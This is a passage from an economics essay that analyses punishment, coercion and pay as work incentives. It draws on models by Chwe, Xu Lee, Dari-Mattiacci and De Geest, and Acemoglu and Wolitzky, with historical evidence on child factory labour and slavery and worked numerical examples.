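Children may also have responded less to money. Samuel Miller, who managed a mill in Nottingham, was one of the few to admit to the commission that the mill beat children. He said it beat only the younger ones, up to 13 or 14. Miller preferred fines but found that they did not keep the boys at their work. He did not say why, but if the boys handed their wages to their parents, a fine would have hurt the parents rather than the boys. That would explain why the mill used the strap even if the boys had excellent alternatives.

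Factory owners did not always want the beatings. Children often worked under adults who earned piece rates and so gained directly from making them work harder. John Bolling, a cotton master, told the commission that beating children could never be in the master's interest, but that he could not stop his spinners from doing it. Some prominent owners, including Robert Owen, banned beating outright. Chwe's model can still apply if the spinner is the principal, but then the alternatives and penalties that matter are the ones between spinner and child.

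### Did mills that beat children pay more?

The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in a 1982 article on corporal punishment and children's wages that if children could choose where to work, a mill known for beatings should have had to pay more to attract them. Chwe's working paper cites this article. Perelman, in *More Stephen Cheung, from my Manufacturing Discontent*, quotes Nardinelli's claim that a child in a competitive industry "would receive compensations for the disamenity of being beaten."

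Chwe's model agrees that a worker who is free to refuse must get something for the risk of a beating. But the amount is small, and it would be hard to find in wage records. Take three mills whose child workers all have an outside option of 0:

- The first pays nothing extra for effort, does not beat anyone, and gets idle workers. It can pay 0.
- The second uses pay and beatings together, and pays 4.5 on average.
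- The third gets effort through rewards alone, and pays 9.

The mill that beats children pays more than the first mill and less than the third. Of the 4.5 it pays, 4 is for effort and 0.5 is compensation for the beatings. Higher wages at mills that used corporal punishment may therefore mostly reflect harder work. Lower wages at those mills would also be consistent with the model, because in the model the workers with the worst alternatives receive both the harshest treatment and the least pay. In the earlier table, the worker with an outside option of −3 earns 1.8 and faces a beating worth 8, while the worker with an outside option of 5 earns 9 and faces none.

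Wages alone therefore cannot show whether Chwe is right about the children. A good test would need to measure what each child could have done instead and how hard each one worked. A wage premium would be evidence on a slightly different question, whether anyone on the workers' side was free to turn the job down.

The evidence of a premium is better for factory discipline in general. In *Factory Discipline* (2003), a teaching chapter, the economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that early nineteenth-century factories paid 17% more per unit of output than workers using the same techniques earned at home or in workshops. Weekly wages were about 60% higher, so factory workers must have produced about a third more each week. The higher pay per unit suggests that workers disliked discipline and could demand more money for accepting it. But the discipline Clark describes consisted mainly of fines,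 lockouts and dismissal, so the 17% does not measure how much more workers would have demanded for accepting beatings.

Perelman doubts that any parent would believe a child made such a calculation. Perelman adds that even if a child did agree to beatings to earn more for the family, that might only show a lack of choices, as when destitute people sold themselves into slavery. The economic historian Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, makes a related criticism of Nardinelli's wider work, questioning whether a model of individual choice realistically describes how young children came to work in factories.

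Testimony from 1833 suggests that wages did influence the decision, but that parents made it. John Redmen, an overseer whom FEE quotes as a witness favourable to the factories, said that some parents placed their children with masters who treated them well, while others chose spinners who ill-treated them "for the sake of higher wages." Bolling described a mother who brought her boy back after he ran away from the mill and asked for him to be beaten there. Bolling refused, but eventually agreed to take the boy back, and she beat him herself.

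If the parent collects the wage and the child takes the beating, the participation constraint protects the parent rather than the child. If the child keeps none of the money, pay has no effect on the child's effort, so the beating for failure has to lower the child's payoff by 10, which leaves the child with an average payoff of −5. The employer still has to pay enough to satisfy the parent. A parent who cares about the child will ask for more, but one who doesn't will accept the going wage, and the employer will pay nothing extra for the pain. The mill can therefore pay a premium that the family accepts freely, and the child can still be much worse off than at home.

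This objection to Nardinelli is stronger than the one about children's calculations, because it holds even if everyone calculated correctly. It also limits Chwe's efficiency result, which requires that the same person accept the contract and bear the pain.

### Rational-choice models and the boat pullers

Chwe's paper discusses the dangers of rational-choice modelling, which explains people's actions as the best available way to get what they want. The factory debate shows two of these dangers.

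Such a model is easy to fit. In the running example, almost any mix of pay and pain that is just enough to produce effort is the best contract for some outside option. An economist who sees a worker paid 2 for success and beaten for failure can explain the beating by concluding that the worker's alternatives were worth −3, but this explanation is empty without independent evidence about those alternatives.

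People can also mistake an explanation for an excuse. If a model shows that the employer gained and the worker accepted, readers may conclude that nobody did anything wrong. Humphries describes Nardinelli's account as an "exculpation of child labor" that follows from how Nardinelli uses economic theory.

A story that economists have told for decades combines both problems. In the usual version, a team of labourers hauls a boat up the Yangtze while an overseer whips anyone who slacks. A shocked foreign visitor objects, and learns that the labourers hired the overseer themselves. The story illustrates the problem of team production. When nobody can see who is pulling, everyone is tempted to slack, and the whole team may gain from paying someone to watch. Clark (1994), in *Factory Discipline*, reaches a similar conclusion about factories for a different reason, arguing that workers lacked the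 self-control to earn more on their own and so "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder."

The story is an odd illustration even in theory. If the pullers shared a fee for the trip, they could have docked a slacker's share and divided it among the others, while a whipping would have given them nothing to divide. They would have had reason to prefer the whip only if the shares were too small to take, or if the threat of losing money later did not work.

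There is also no good evidence that it happened. A blog post, *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them*, traces the story to the economist Steven Cheung, who travelled by river through Guangxi, in southern China, as a seven-year-old refugee during the war. Men on the bank were dragging the boat with ropes, an overseer carried a whip, and Cheung's mother said that the boatmen had hired the overseer. Cheung told the story to the economist John McManus in 1970 and later tried to talk him out of publishing it, but McManus published it in 1975.

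The details of the story changed as others repeated it. The route Cheung took was nowhere near the Yangtze. McManus's version includes an American lady. In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, a titled English woman is on a nineteenth-century boat trip, and the men on the bank have become oarsmen. The article presents this version as a quotation from a 1983 work by Cheung, but the page it cites contains none of these details.

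The same post quotes the economist Ronald Coase on why economists make such mistakes. Coase wrote in 2006 that if economists believe they already know from theory how people behave, they see little need to study what people actually did. Cheung used the story as an example in 1983, but by 2018 he was willing to consider that his mother had made it up to entertain him.

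## When punishing costs the employer less than rewarding

In the models so far, hurting a worker costs the employer nothing. In practice, someone has to carry out the punishment, the worker may resist, and a badly beaten worker gets less done the next day. Xu Lee includes such costs in a model that otherwise closely resembles Chwe's. Raising the worker's utility by one unit costs the employer 1, and lowering it by one unit costs λ. If λ is 3, a beating that lowers the worker's utility by 10 units costs the employer 30.

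### The rule for choosing between them

Since only the gap between the two payoffs affects effort, the employer can cut the reward for success by one unit, make the punishment for failure one unit harsher, and still get the effort. This saves the employer 1 each time a diligent worker succeeds and costs λ each time one fails. Punishment is the cheaper incentive if

λ(1 − p₁) < p₁

The cost of effort and an idle worker's chance of success determine how large the gap must be, but they don't appear in the rule because the employer needs the same gap whether it punishes or rewards. In the running example, diligent workers succeed nine times in ten, so punishing costs the employer less whenever λ is below 9.

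The table shows the cost of motivating a worker whose outside option is 0 with 5 in pay for success and a beating worth 5 for failure. Rewards alone would cost 9.

| λ | Average pay | Average cost of beatings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

When λ is 8, beatings save the employer only 0.5, while the worker loses a rent of 5. A profit-seeking employer will still use them, even though nine-tenths of the worker's loss is waste. The cost of punishing determines whether the employer uses pain at all, but it doesn't change which workers are at risk, because the outside-option thresholds are the same as in Chwe's model.

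A noisier task might succeed with probability 0.1 if the worker idles and 0.5 if the worker makes the effort. Effort still raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the gap must still be 10. But half the workers who make the effort fail, so the employer would have to punish failure as often as it would have to reward success. Punishing then costs the employer less only if λ is below 1.

Compassion can also discourage punishment. Xu Lee considers a principal, such as a parent, who counts a share ρ of the agent's gains and losses as their own. If punishing has no other downside for the principal and the agent cannot leave, the principal chooses punishment when ρ < p₁, so sympathy protects the agent little when the work rarely fails. In the running example, someone who counted 80% of the worker's suffering as their own would still choose punishment, because replacing one unit of reward with punishment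 lowers the worker's payoff by 1, which the principal counts as a loss of 0.8, but saves 0.9 in pay.

Costly punishment can even lead an employer to demand work that isn't worth doing. In one of Xu Lee's examples, effort raises the average value of output by 0.9 but lowers the worker's utility by 1. The worker's outside option is −1 and λ is 1.2, so lowering the worker's utility costs the employer more per unit than raising it. The employer still demands the effort because getting it costs only 0.88. Xu Lee proves that this happens only when the outside option is negative.

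### Why workers can lose by becoming more productive

As effort becomes more effective, diligent workers fail less often, so the employer has to punish less often. At some point, punishing becomes cheaper than rewarding. The employer then switches to punishment, and the worker's payoff drops sharply.

Suppose λ is 3, effort costs 4, an idle worker succeeds half the time, and the outside option is −5. Success is worth 100 to the employer, enough to make effort worth inducing in every row of the table. The employer switches from rewarding to punishing when the diligent worker's chance of success passes 0.75.

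| Chance of success with effort | Pay after success | Pain after failure | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.74 | 16.7 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 11.7 | −5 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8.9 | −4.4 |

Even before the switch, the worker's rent shrinks because a smaller bonus can motivate someone whose effort makes more difference. After the switch, the worker gets no more than the outside option. The payoff recovers slightly at the bottom of the table, since the worker needs a smaller threat and rarely fails.

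Xu Lee applies this to a school that sets different incentives for different pupils. The weakest pupils get only rewards, the strongest face punishments that they can usually avoid, and those in the middle are the least happy. Xu Lee also uses the model to explain why capitalist societies reward productive labour while feudal societies punished unproductive labour, a question the economist Donald Wittman asked in 1984. Xu Lee's answer is that the results of simple work reveal effort more clearly than those of skilled work, so punishment costs the employer less when the work is simple. That may be part of the answer, but feudal lords also had legal powers over their peasants that modern employers lack. Wittman's own explanation was that such powers make punishment cheaper to administer.

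### How one threat can discipline many workers

Punishment can cost an employer little because the employer seldom has to carry out a threat that works. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect*, point out that a threat that isn't carried out can also be made again.

In one example, a criminal threatens to destroy a painting worth $100 unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, and the next day the criminal returns with the same threat. After two payments, the owner has spent $180 to protect a $100 painting. The criminal could never get $180 of effort by offering a $100 reward, because he would have to hand it over the first time the owner complied.

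The same thing works with many people at once. Suppose ten workers each find the effort of a job as bad as losing 4, and a beating as bad as losing 5. An overseer can see who is working but has time for only one beating a day. The overseer checks the workers in an order they know and beats the first shirker. The first worker would certainly be beaten for shirking, and so works. That leaves the beating available for the second worker, who therefore works too, and the same reasoning applies to the rest. The threat of one beating gets all ten to work, and the overseer beats nobody. To get the same effort with rewards, the employer would need to give the workers 40 in total.

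*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest 2017) gives the extreme example of a dictator who enslaves seven billion people with a single bullet. Each person in turn prefers slavery to being shot, so the dictator never fires and can use the same bullet to threaten the next person. The paper concludes that this multiplication of threats makes law enforcement cheap but also gives punishment a risk of abuse that rewards do not have.

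The workers could defeat the overseer by agreeing that all ten will refuse to work. Only one would be beaten, and the others could compensate that worker and still come out far ahead. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that once workers can make such agreements, the threatened punishment has to be as large as their combined cost of effort, as a reward would have to be. This gives rulers a reason to impose curfews and restrict the right to associate. *Reaction time* (2025) models a protest movement and finds that a slow ruler's threat also loses its force, because by the time the ruler can act, the punishment is spread across many offenders.

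### Mistakes, unknown ability and damage

The overseer's threat cost the employer little partly because the overseer could see who was working. If the overseer can see only results, a diligent worker sometimes fails and receives the one beating, which leaves no threat for the others. Suppose the ten workers each do the task in the running example, and the overseer beats only the first one who fails. The tenth worker is at risk only if the other nine all succeed, which happens 39% of the time. To keep the tenth worker working, the harm from the beating would have to be 26 instead of 10. Using one threat for all ten workers still saves the employer something, but much less than when the overseer could see effort.

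Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that mistaking an idle worker for a diligent one weakens incentives as much as the reverse mistake, whether the employer uses rewards or punishments. But punishment becomes more expensive when the employer wrongly punishes diligent workers, and rewards become more expensive when idle workers collect bonuses.

An employer also may not know what each worker can do. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give the example of a task worth $100 that costs one person $90 in effort and another $110. Only the first should do it, but an employer who can't tell them apart has to set the same penalty for both. They suggest that a rule requiring everyone to compose good music would mostly punish people who can't, which helps explain why societies encourage composers with rewards. If rewards and punishments cost the same per unit and there are no mistakes, punishment is cheaper as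 long as most people will comply.

Suppose that, in the running example, a quarter of the workers lack the skill for the task and the employer cannot identify them. These workers succeed half the time whether or not they make an effort, so they don't make one. The overall success rate falls from 90% to 80%, and punishing now costs the employer less than rewarding only if λ is below 4, compared with 9 when every worker has the skill.

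Beatings can also injure a worker whose labour the employer needs. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that the cost of whipping someone can be measured by the hours that person is then unable to work. In the running example, a diligent worker produces 27 per task on average. A beating worth 10 would have to cost the employer 90, or more than three tasks' output, before rewards became cheaper. In the noisier task, a loss of 10, less than one task's output, would be enough. A slave owner, unlike an employer who hires workers by the day, also bears the loss when a permanent injury lowers the slave's price.

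### Slavery and the quality of information

In *Slavery and Information*, Dari-Mattiacci (2013) used the effect of mistakes to explain why some slaves received rewards, including their freedom, while others were mainly beaten. He argued that masters rewarded slaves whose work they had trouble judging.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest present the cost comparison behind this argument. The master receives a signal of whether each slave worked, and it is wrong with probability ε in either case. If every slave works, the master rewards a share 1 − ε of them under a reward scheme and punishes a share ε under a punishment scheme. This gives Xu Lee's rule again, with 1 − ε in place of p₁. If the signal is wrong one time in ten, punishment costs the master less as long as λ is below 9. If it is wrong four times in ten, λ has to be below 1.5.

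The model therefore predicts beatings for work that a master can easily check and rewards for work that is hard to check. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest write that Roman masters used punishment for simple physical tasks and rewards for complex ones, such as running a business. Dari-Mattiacci tests the prediction on manumission, the freeing of slaves, and finds that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves were more likely to be freed if they worked in occupations where masters knew less about their work.

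Poor information cannot produce this pattern by itself; punishing must also cost the master more than rewarding. As long as the signal is right more often than it is wrong, the threshold for λ stays above 1, so a master for whom punishing cost no more than rewarding would always punish. Punishment plausibly did cost more for a slave who ran a business, because such a slave would have been expensive to replace and could do a lot of harm if resentful. But then the slaves who were hardest to judge were probably also the most expensive to punish, and manumission rates alone cannot separate the two causes. The quality of information matters for copied workers too, if their employer can inspect them more closely than a master could watch a slave.

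Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, assumes instead that pain can make people work harder but not more carefully. Fear and anger raise arousal, which helps with physical exertion but interferes with mental work. Owners should therefore use pain for work that needs mainly effort, such as hauling ore, and ordinary rewards for work that needs care. Part of the evidence is an estimate that at most a quarter of soldiers under attack managed to fire their rifles, though being shot at is not much like working under an overseer. Carelessness also matters more in some kinds of farming than in others. Fenoaltea calculates that an American slave worked with easily damaged capital worth about a quarter of an average slave's price, while in a Roman vineyard, planting alone cost about five times the price of an ordinary slave per worker.

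Both theories predict that skilled slaves will receive better treatment, so either one fits much of the evidence. Fenoaltea notes that slaves who mined precious metal in the Chocó region of Colombia often gained their freedom, and attributes this to the care needed to extract metal from river deposits. But a slave sifting gravel for gold could easily hide some of it, so the master's poor information explains the case equally well. A better test would use jobs for which the theories make different predictions. If the work requires great care but anyone can check the result, Fenoaltea's premise favours rewards and Dari-Mattiacci's favours punishment.

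Manumission may also have had nothing to do with incentives. John McDonogh of New Orleans let his slaves, who included skilled builders, buy their freedom over time. He refused an offer of $5,000 for one who could buy himself for $600, and Fenoaltea takes this refusal as a sign of philanthropy rather than profit-seeking.

### Whether the employer would carry out the threat

All of these calculations assume that the employer does what the contract specifies. But once the worker's effort is in the past, the employer gains nothing immediate by paying for a beating or a bonus. Xu Lee therefore also models an employer who cannot commit in advance and who deals with the same worker repeatedly.

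In this version, the worker cannot leave and thinks only about the current period. The employer values the next period's profit at a fraction δ of this period's. If the employer ever fails to pay a promised reward or carry out a threatened punishment, the worker stops believing the employer's promises and threats and never makes the effort again. Even mercy leads to shirking because, as Xu Lee argues, a threat loses its force once people see that it is empty.

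If λ is 2 in the running example, the cheapest scheme for a worker who cannot leave is to pay nothing and inflict a beating worth 10 after failure. The beating costs the employer 20 today. It preserves effort that adds 12 to the value of the work in each later period, while future beatings cost an average of 2 per period. The employer will carry out the beating only if δ is at least 2/3.

If δ is 0.6, the worker will not believe this threat. The employer can still get the effort by splitting the incentive into about 5.3 in pay for success and a beating worth about 4.7 for failure. Each part is then small enough that the employer would carry it out. This costs the employer about 5.7 per period instead of 2, and the worker gets paid even though the employer does not need pay to keep the worker in the job. If δ is below about 0.56, no scheme is credible and the worker idles.

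Credibility therefore limits how harsh punishment can be, but only when the employer loses something by punishing. If λ is zero, the employer loses nothing by carrying out any threat, however severe. Kindness does not always make threats less believable. Xu Lee points out that more caring parents may be more likely to follow through, because they value the child's future good behaviour more.

### A laboratory test of punishment

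Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015), in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, tested both the cost of punishing and the ability to commit. In their experiment, 216 Williams College students played ten rounds in anonymous pairs. One player was in effect an employer and the other a worker, though the instructions used neutral language. Each student played each role five times.

The employer started each round with 100 points and the worker with 20. The employer paid the worker a wage of 20 to 90 points, which did not depend on effort. The worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 3. Each level gave the employer another 30 points, and the four levels cost the worker 0, 4, 10 and 18 points. In most groups, the employer could also spend up to 5 points on punishment. Each point spent took 1 point from the worker if punishment was weak and 3 if it was strong, so λ was 1 or 1/3. Some employers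 announced in advance how they would punish each level of effort, and the computer carried out those punishments. Others chose the punishment after the worker had acted, some before learning the worker's effort level and some after.

If everyone cared only about their own points, workers would make no effort without punishment, and employers would pay the minimum wage. Threats made in advance would raise effort to 1 if punishment was weak and to 2 if it was strong. Employers who decided afterwards whether to punish would not spend anything on it, so workers would ignore the possibility.

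| Punishment available | Average effort | Average wage | Joint gain after punishment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 48.7 | 26.3 |
| Weak, announced in advance | 0.59 | 32.9 | 10.2 |
| Strong, announced in advance | 1.30 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| Weak, chosen afterwards | 0.88 | 47.1 | 19.8 |
| Strong, chosen afterwards without seeing effort | 0.91 | 35.4 | 16.6 |
| Strong, chosen afterwards after seeing effort | 1.12 | 50.0 | 22.5 |

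Weak punishment announced in advance clearly reduced effort. Strong punishment announced in advance raised it, but the increase over all rounds was not statistically significant (p = 0.188). It became significant when Aquino and colleagues excluded each student's first turn as employer or worker (p = 0.034). No punishment chosen afterwards raised effort above the level without punishment.

Earlier researchers had suggested that threats backfire because workers resent them. Aquino and colleagues found little sign of this. On average, workers put in more effort than their own financial interest required. Threats backfired mostly because employers cut wages when they could punish, and workers put in less effort when paid less. At any given wage, workers facing weak punishment put in as much effort as workers facing none.

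Many employers also designed their threats poorly. When punishment was weak, only 37% of the announced schemes gave a worker who cared only about points a reason to make any effort, compared with 57% when it was strong. Some employers punished moderate effort so heavily that the worker did better by making none. Employers made fewer such mistakes with practice. In the final turn, strong punishment announced in advance produced a joint gain of 35.2, compared with 19.4 without punishment, though a single turn is weak evidence.

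Over the whole experiment, strong punishment announced in advance raised employers' average earnings from 83.1 to 101.6 points and lowered workers' from 63.2 to 45.2. The total barely changed, which matches the prediction that punishment that costs the employer little mainly transfers the worker's rent to the employer. However, the penalties were small sums of money that nobody received, and the workers could not refuse the job. Effort was also perfectly visible, so the experiment does not show how employers behave when they might punish a diligent worker by mistake.

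In an experiment by Casal, Maijanen and colleagues, reported in *Punishment Incentives in Principal-Agent Dynamics*, the possibility of punishment led employees to choose projects with higher returns for the manager, but here too it did not fully achieve its purpose.

### Guilt as a penalty without an enforcer

An employer can avoid some of these problems if workers punish themselves. *Motivational investments and financial incentives* (Ghatak and Wahhaj, 2025) models an employer who spends money to make workers feel guiltier about falling short of a social norm, but cannot change the norm itself. Guilt depends on effort, which the worker knows, so workers are not mistakenly punished for bad luck. The employer also pays for the guilt in advance, and so has no costly threat to carry out later.

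Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer, the worker chooses a chance of success e at an effort cost of e²/2, and the worker's outside option is worth 0. An employer who relies on pay alone will offer 0.4 for success. The worker then chooses e = 0.4 and gets 0.08 on average, after subtracting the cost of effort.

Now suppose the norm is 0.8, the efficient level of effort, and a worker who falls short feels guilt of (0.8 − e)²/8. The employer's best bonus drops to 0.3, and the worker still chooses an effort of 0.4, because the employer uses the guilt to save on pay rather than to raise effort. The worker's average payoff falls to 0.02, with 0.04 of the loss due to lower pay and 0.02 to guilt. The employer's profit rises from 0.16 to 0.20, before subtracting the cost of instilling the guilt. Nobody punishes the worker by mistake, but the worker feels guilty every time, because meeting the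 norm would leave the worker worse off than falling short and feeling guilty.

This substitution works only if the worker has a rent to lose. When the participation constraint binds, a worker who expects to feel guilty demands more pay to take the job. Ghatak and Wahhaj show that guilt and pay then rise and fall together as the cost of instilling guilt changes. A better outside option leads the employer to use less guilt and more pay, just as it leads Chwe's employer to use less pain.

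Ghatak and Wahhaj compared the model with case studies and surveys of management practices, using national unemployment rates and workers' human capital as rough measures of outside options. The results were broadly consistent with the model. But those measures also reflect many other differences between countries and workforces, so the surveys are weak evidence that employers use guilt because their workers lack better alternatives.

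## Forcing a worker to accept the job

In every scheme so far, the employer has had to make accepting the job at least as good for the worker as refusing it. An employer can also meet that condition by making refusal worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give examples such as hiring guards to stop workers escaping, confiscating workers' identity papers, and cultivating courts and politicians who take the employer's side. They call all such spending "guns". Chwe took the worker's outside option as fixed, but in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, g units of guns lower it from u to u − g.

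Guns, unlike the whip, are a threat against workers who turn the job down. In the model the threat works, so nobody refuses and the employer never carries it out, but it makes workers accept worse terms. The employer still has to buy the guns, because the threat wouldn't be credible without them.

The model starts with an employer who already has a worker and does not have to compete for one. The employer buys a quantity g of guns and at the same time offers a contract, which sets a wage and a punishment for each result. Neither can be negative. Punishing costs the employer nothing, but the cost per gun rises with the number bought. A worker who refuses the contract suffers a loss of g and escapes to the outside option, and the employer gets nothing.

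### Guns in the running example

Suppose g units of guns cost g²/2, and the worker has no savings and an outside option of 0. Without guns, the employer pays the worker 5 for success and punishes failure with a beating that the worker values at −5. Each unit of guns makes refusal one unit worse, so the employer can lower both payoffs by one unit and the worker will still accept. The gap between the payoffs stays at 10, so the worker still makes the effort.

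Each extra unit of guns saves the employer one unit of pay when the worker succeeds, which happens nine times in ten. The harsher beating doesn't change the employer's costs. The extra unit is therefore worth 0.9 to the employer, who keeps buying guns until the next unit costs that much, at g = 0.9.

| What the employer can use | After success | After failure | Employer keeps | Worker's average payoff | Total |
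|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | paid 10 | paid 0 | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Pay and beatings | paid 5 | beating worth 5 | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Pay, beatings and guns | paid 4.1 | beating worth 5.9 | 22.905 | −0.9 | 22.005 |

The employer gains 0.405 from the guns, and the worker loses 0.9, of which 0.81 is lower pay and 0.09 is extra pain. The employer spends half of what it saves on pay on the guns.

If the employer could only offer pay, this worker would have a rent of 5 and would already much prefer the job to refusing it. Using guns to make a small threat against refusing would therefore change nothing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky include punishments in the model partly because guns affect the terms only once the whip has taken away the worker's rent.

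Savings can protect a worker from being whipped, but they don't stop the employer from using guns to force him to accept the job. If the worker had enough money to pay fines, each unit of guns would let the employer cut the wage for success and raise the fine for failure. The employer would save a full unit whether the worker succeeded or failed, and so would buy 1 unit of guns instead of 0.9.

### The best contract

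In the full model, the worker can choose any level of effort, and this sets the chance of success, a. The effort lowers the worker's utility by c(a), which rises ever more steeply with a and grows without limit as a approaches 1. As before, s and f are the worker's payoffs after success and failure, and V is the value of success to the employer.

The worker raises a until a little more effort costs as much as it gains, so the gap between the payoffs must equal the marginal cost of effort, c′(a):

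s − f = c′(a)

The participation constraint now has the guns in it. It holds with equality, because an employer with room to spare could pay less or demand more effort:

as + (1 − a)f − c(a) = u − g

Solving the two equations gives the wage after success and the punishment after failure:

wage after success = c(a) + (1 − a)c′(a) + u − g

punishment after failure = ac′(a) − c(a) − u + g

The contract does not punish success or pay a wage for failure. The employer never both pays and punishes for the same result, because cutting the wage and the punishment by the same amount would save money and leave the worker no worse off.

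It takes another step to show that the employer pays nothing for failure. Suppose it did pay something. The worker would then receive money after either result, and the employer would bear the whole cost of any extra effort through wages. It would want effort up to the point where the marginal cost of effort equals V. But the gap between the two payments would then have to be V as well. The employer would hand over the full value of every success, plus the payment for failure whatever happened, and so would lose money on the job. (In the running example, a worker with very good alternatives does get something for failure. Effort there has only two levels, so the gap never has to exceed 10.)

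### Why effort and coercion rise together

Each unit of guns lowers the wage for success by one unit. The employer pays that wage with probability a, so each unit of guns saves a on average, and the employer buys guns until the next unit costs a. An employer who wants more effort has to pay for success more often, and so gains more from lowering the wage. Guns also make success cheaper to reward, which makes the employer want more effort. Economists call guns and effort complements, because having more of one makes the other more valuable.

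Suppose success in the running example is worth only 11. With pay and beatings, the employer would keep 5.4 by getting the worker to make the effort and 5.5 by letting the worker idle, so the employer lets the worker idle. With guns, the employer would keep 5.805 by getting the worker to make the effort, so the employer buys guns and demands it. The worker's payoff falls from 0 to −0.9.

To see how the amount of coercion varies, suppose effort can take any level and each halving of the chance of failure costs the worker the same, about 0.69. (In symbols, c(a) = −ln(1 − a).)

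| Value of success | Outside option | Cost of guns | Chance of success | Guns | Average pay | Worker's payoff | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | no guns available | 0.66 | 0 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0 | g²/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.09 | −0.71 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | g²/2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.46 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0 | g²/2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.78 | −0.86 | 4.70 |
| 4 | 0 | g²/4 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.68 | −1.51 | 1.77 |
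| 4 | −3 | g²/2 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0 | −3.37 | 3.56 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that employers buy more guns when workers have worse alternatives, even though workers with good alternatives have more reason to leave. When the outside option falls from 1 to 0, the employer demands more effort, pays for success more often and buys more guns. The worker's payoff falls by 1.09, which is more than the drop in the outside option.

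A more productive employer also leaves the worker worse off. When success is worth 8 instead of 4, the worker's payoff falls from −0.71 to −0.86. In an ordinary labour market, workers usually gain from moving to a more productive firm because they get some of its profits. A coerced worker gets none, and higher productivity gives the employer more reason to buy guns.

In the same comparison, average pay rises from 1.09 to 1.78 because the worker puts in much more effort, but the worker is still worse off. With other costs, pay could fall instead. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found in 1974 that slaves in the American South were productive and that their income was close to that of comparable free workers. In this model, both findings can be true while the workers are much worse off than free ones, so neither is evidence that slavery was benign or efficient.

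Acemoglu and Wolitzky state the rule about alternatives without exceptions, but the last row of the table is one. The rule fails once the wage for success reaches zero, because guns then can't reduce pay any further. The worker with an outside option of −3 works hardest and is paid nothing, yet the employer buys only about half as many guns as for the worker with an outside option of 0. In the running example, a worker whose outside option is −5 also works for no pay already, so guns would save the employer nothing. The model therefore predicts the most coercion for workers with poor alternatives whom the employer still has to pay something, because workers who are desperate enough will accept the job without coercion.

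### Why coercion always lowers the total, and why Chwe's answer differs

Each unit of guns lowers the worker's utility by one unit. The employer gains at most a share a of that unit, because it saves pay only after success, and it must also pay for the guns. The sum of the worker's utility and the employer's profit therefore falls.

The extra effort doesn't change this. If an employer removed the guns from any contract it offers with them and raised the worker's payoffs by g, the worker would gain g and the employer would lose less than g, so the total would rise. The employer might then prefer another contract, but it would switch only to raise its own profit, and the worker would still get u. The total is therefore always higher without guns. When success is worth 11 in the running example, the total is 5.5 with an idle worker and about 4.9 with a coerced one.

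Output minus the cost of effort can still rise, so a coercive system can look efficient by this measure. In the table, introducing guns raises it from 1.56 to 1.60. If guns are cheap enough, even this measure eventually falls, because the employer pushes the worker past the efficient chance of success. That chance is 0.75 in the example, and an employer who can buy guns at half price pushes the worker to 0.76. The employer demands too much effort because the worker has no money and effort is all the employer can take.

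Chwe's model typically leads to the opposite conclusion about efficiency because the worker can still turn down the job on the same terms as before. The employer must therefore compensate the worker for any pain, and so bears its full cost. With guns, the employer bears only part of the cost.

Both verdicts can be right about the same job. In the running example with success worth 20, the whip raises the total from 10 to 13.5, and guns then lower it by 0.495. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not test whether whipping is efficient, because the employer in their "no coercion" case can still whip. In the first row of the table, where there are no guns, a worker who fails still gets a beating worth 0.85. Their result supports protecting a worker's freedom to refuse, but leaves open whether the law should also ban beatings that a worker has accepted.

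### Does scarce labour lead to more coercion?

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce, because free workers are then expensive. The Caribbean seems to fit, since Europeans brought slaves to islands whose populations had collapsed. But many historians argue that serfdom declined in Western Europe because the Black Death made labour scarce and gave peasants somewhere better to go. Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that population losses in Eastern Europe came with more serfdom.

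Acemoglu and Wolitzky reconcile these accounts by modelling many employers and workers in one market. When labour is scarce, output falls and its price rises, so success is worth more and employers coerce more. Scarcity also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which improves the alternatives of anyone who escapes and so reduces coercion. Overall, scarcity increases coercion if it directly raises the value of the work by more than it raises the outside option. Copying workers would make labour abundant, which would reverse both effects.

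In the table's example, as long as the wage is above zero, effort and guns depend only on the difference between the value of success and the outside option. Employers therefore buy more guns if a plague raises the value of success by 2 and the outside option by 1, and fewer if it raises them by 1 and 2 respectively. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the first case was more likely in Eastern Europe, because Western demand was pushing up the price of grain and the towns a serf might run to were few and weak.

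Employers also affect each other's workers. Someone who escapes may run into another coercive employer, with probability γ, or get away to a free wage ũ. If employers use G units of guns on average, the value of escaping is

u = ũ − γG/(1 − γ)

When half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, each unit of guns that other employers use lowers a worker's outside option by one unit. When four in five do, each unit lowers it by four. In the running example, with a free wage of 0 and γ at one half, every employer still buys 0.9 units, but each worker ends up at −1.8 instead of −0.9, and half of the 1.8 loss comes from other employers' guns.

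A scarcity of workers can also discourage coercion, because some guns go unused if employers have to buy them before they know whether they will find a worker. An employer with an even chance of finding a worker in effect pays double for each gun used, and in the running example would buy 0.45 units.

### Selling workers, learning skills and costly punishment

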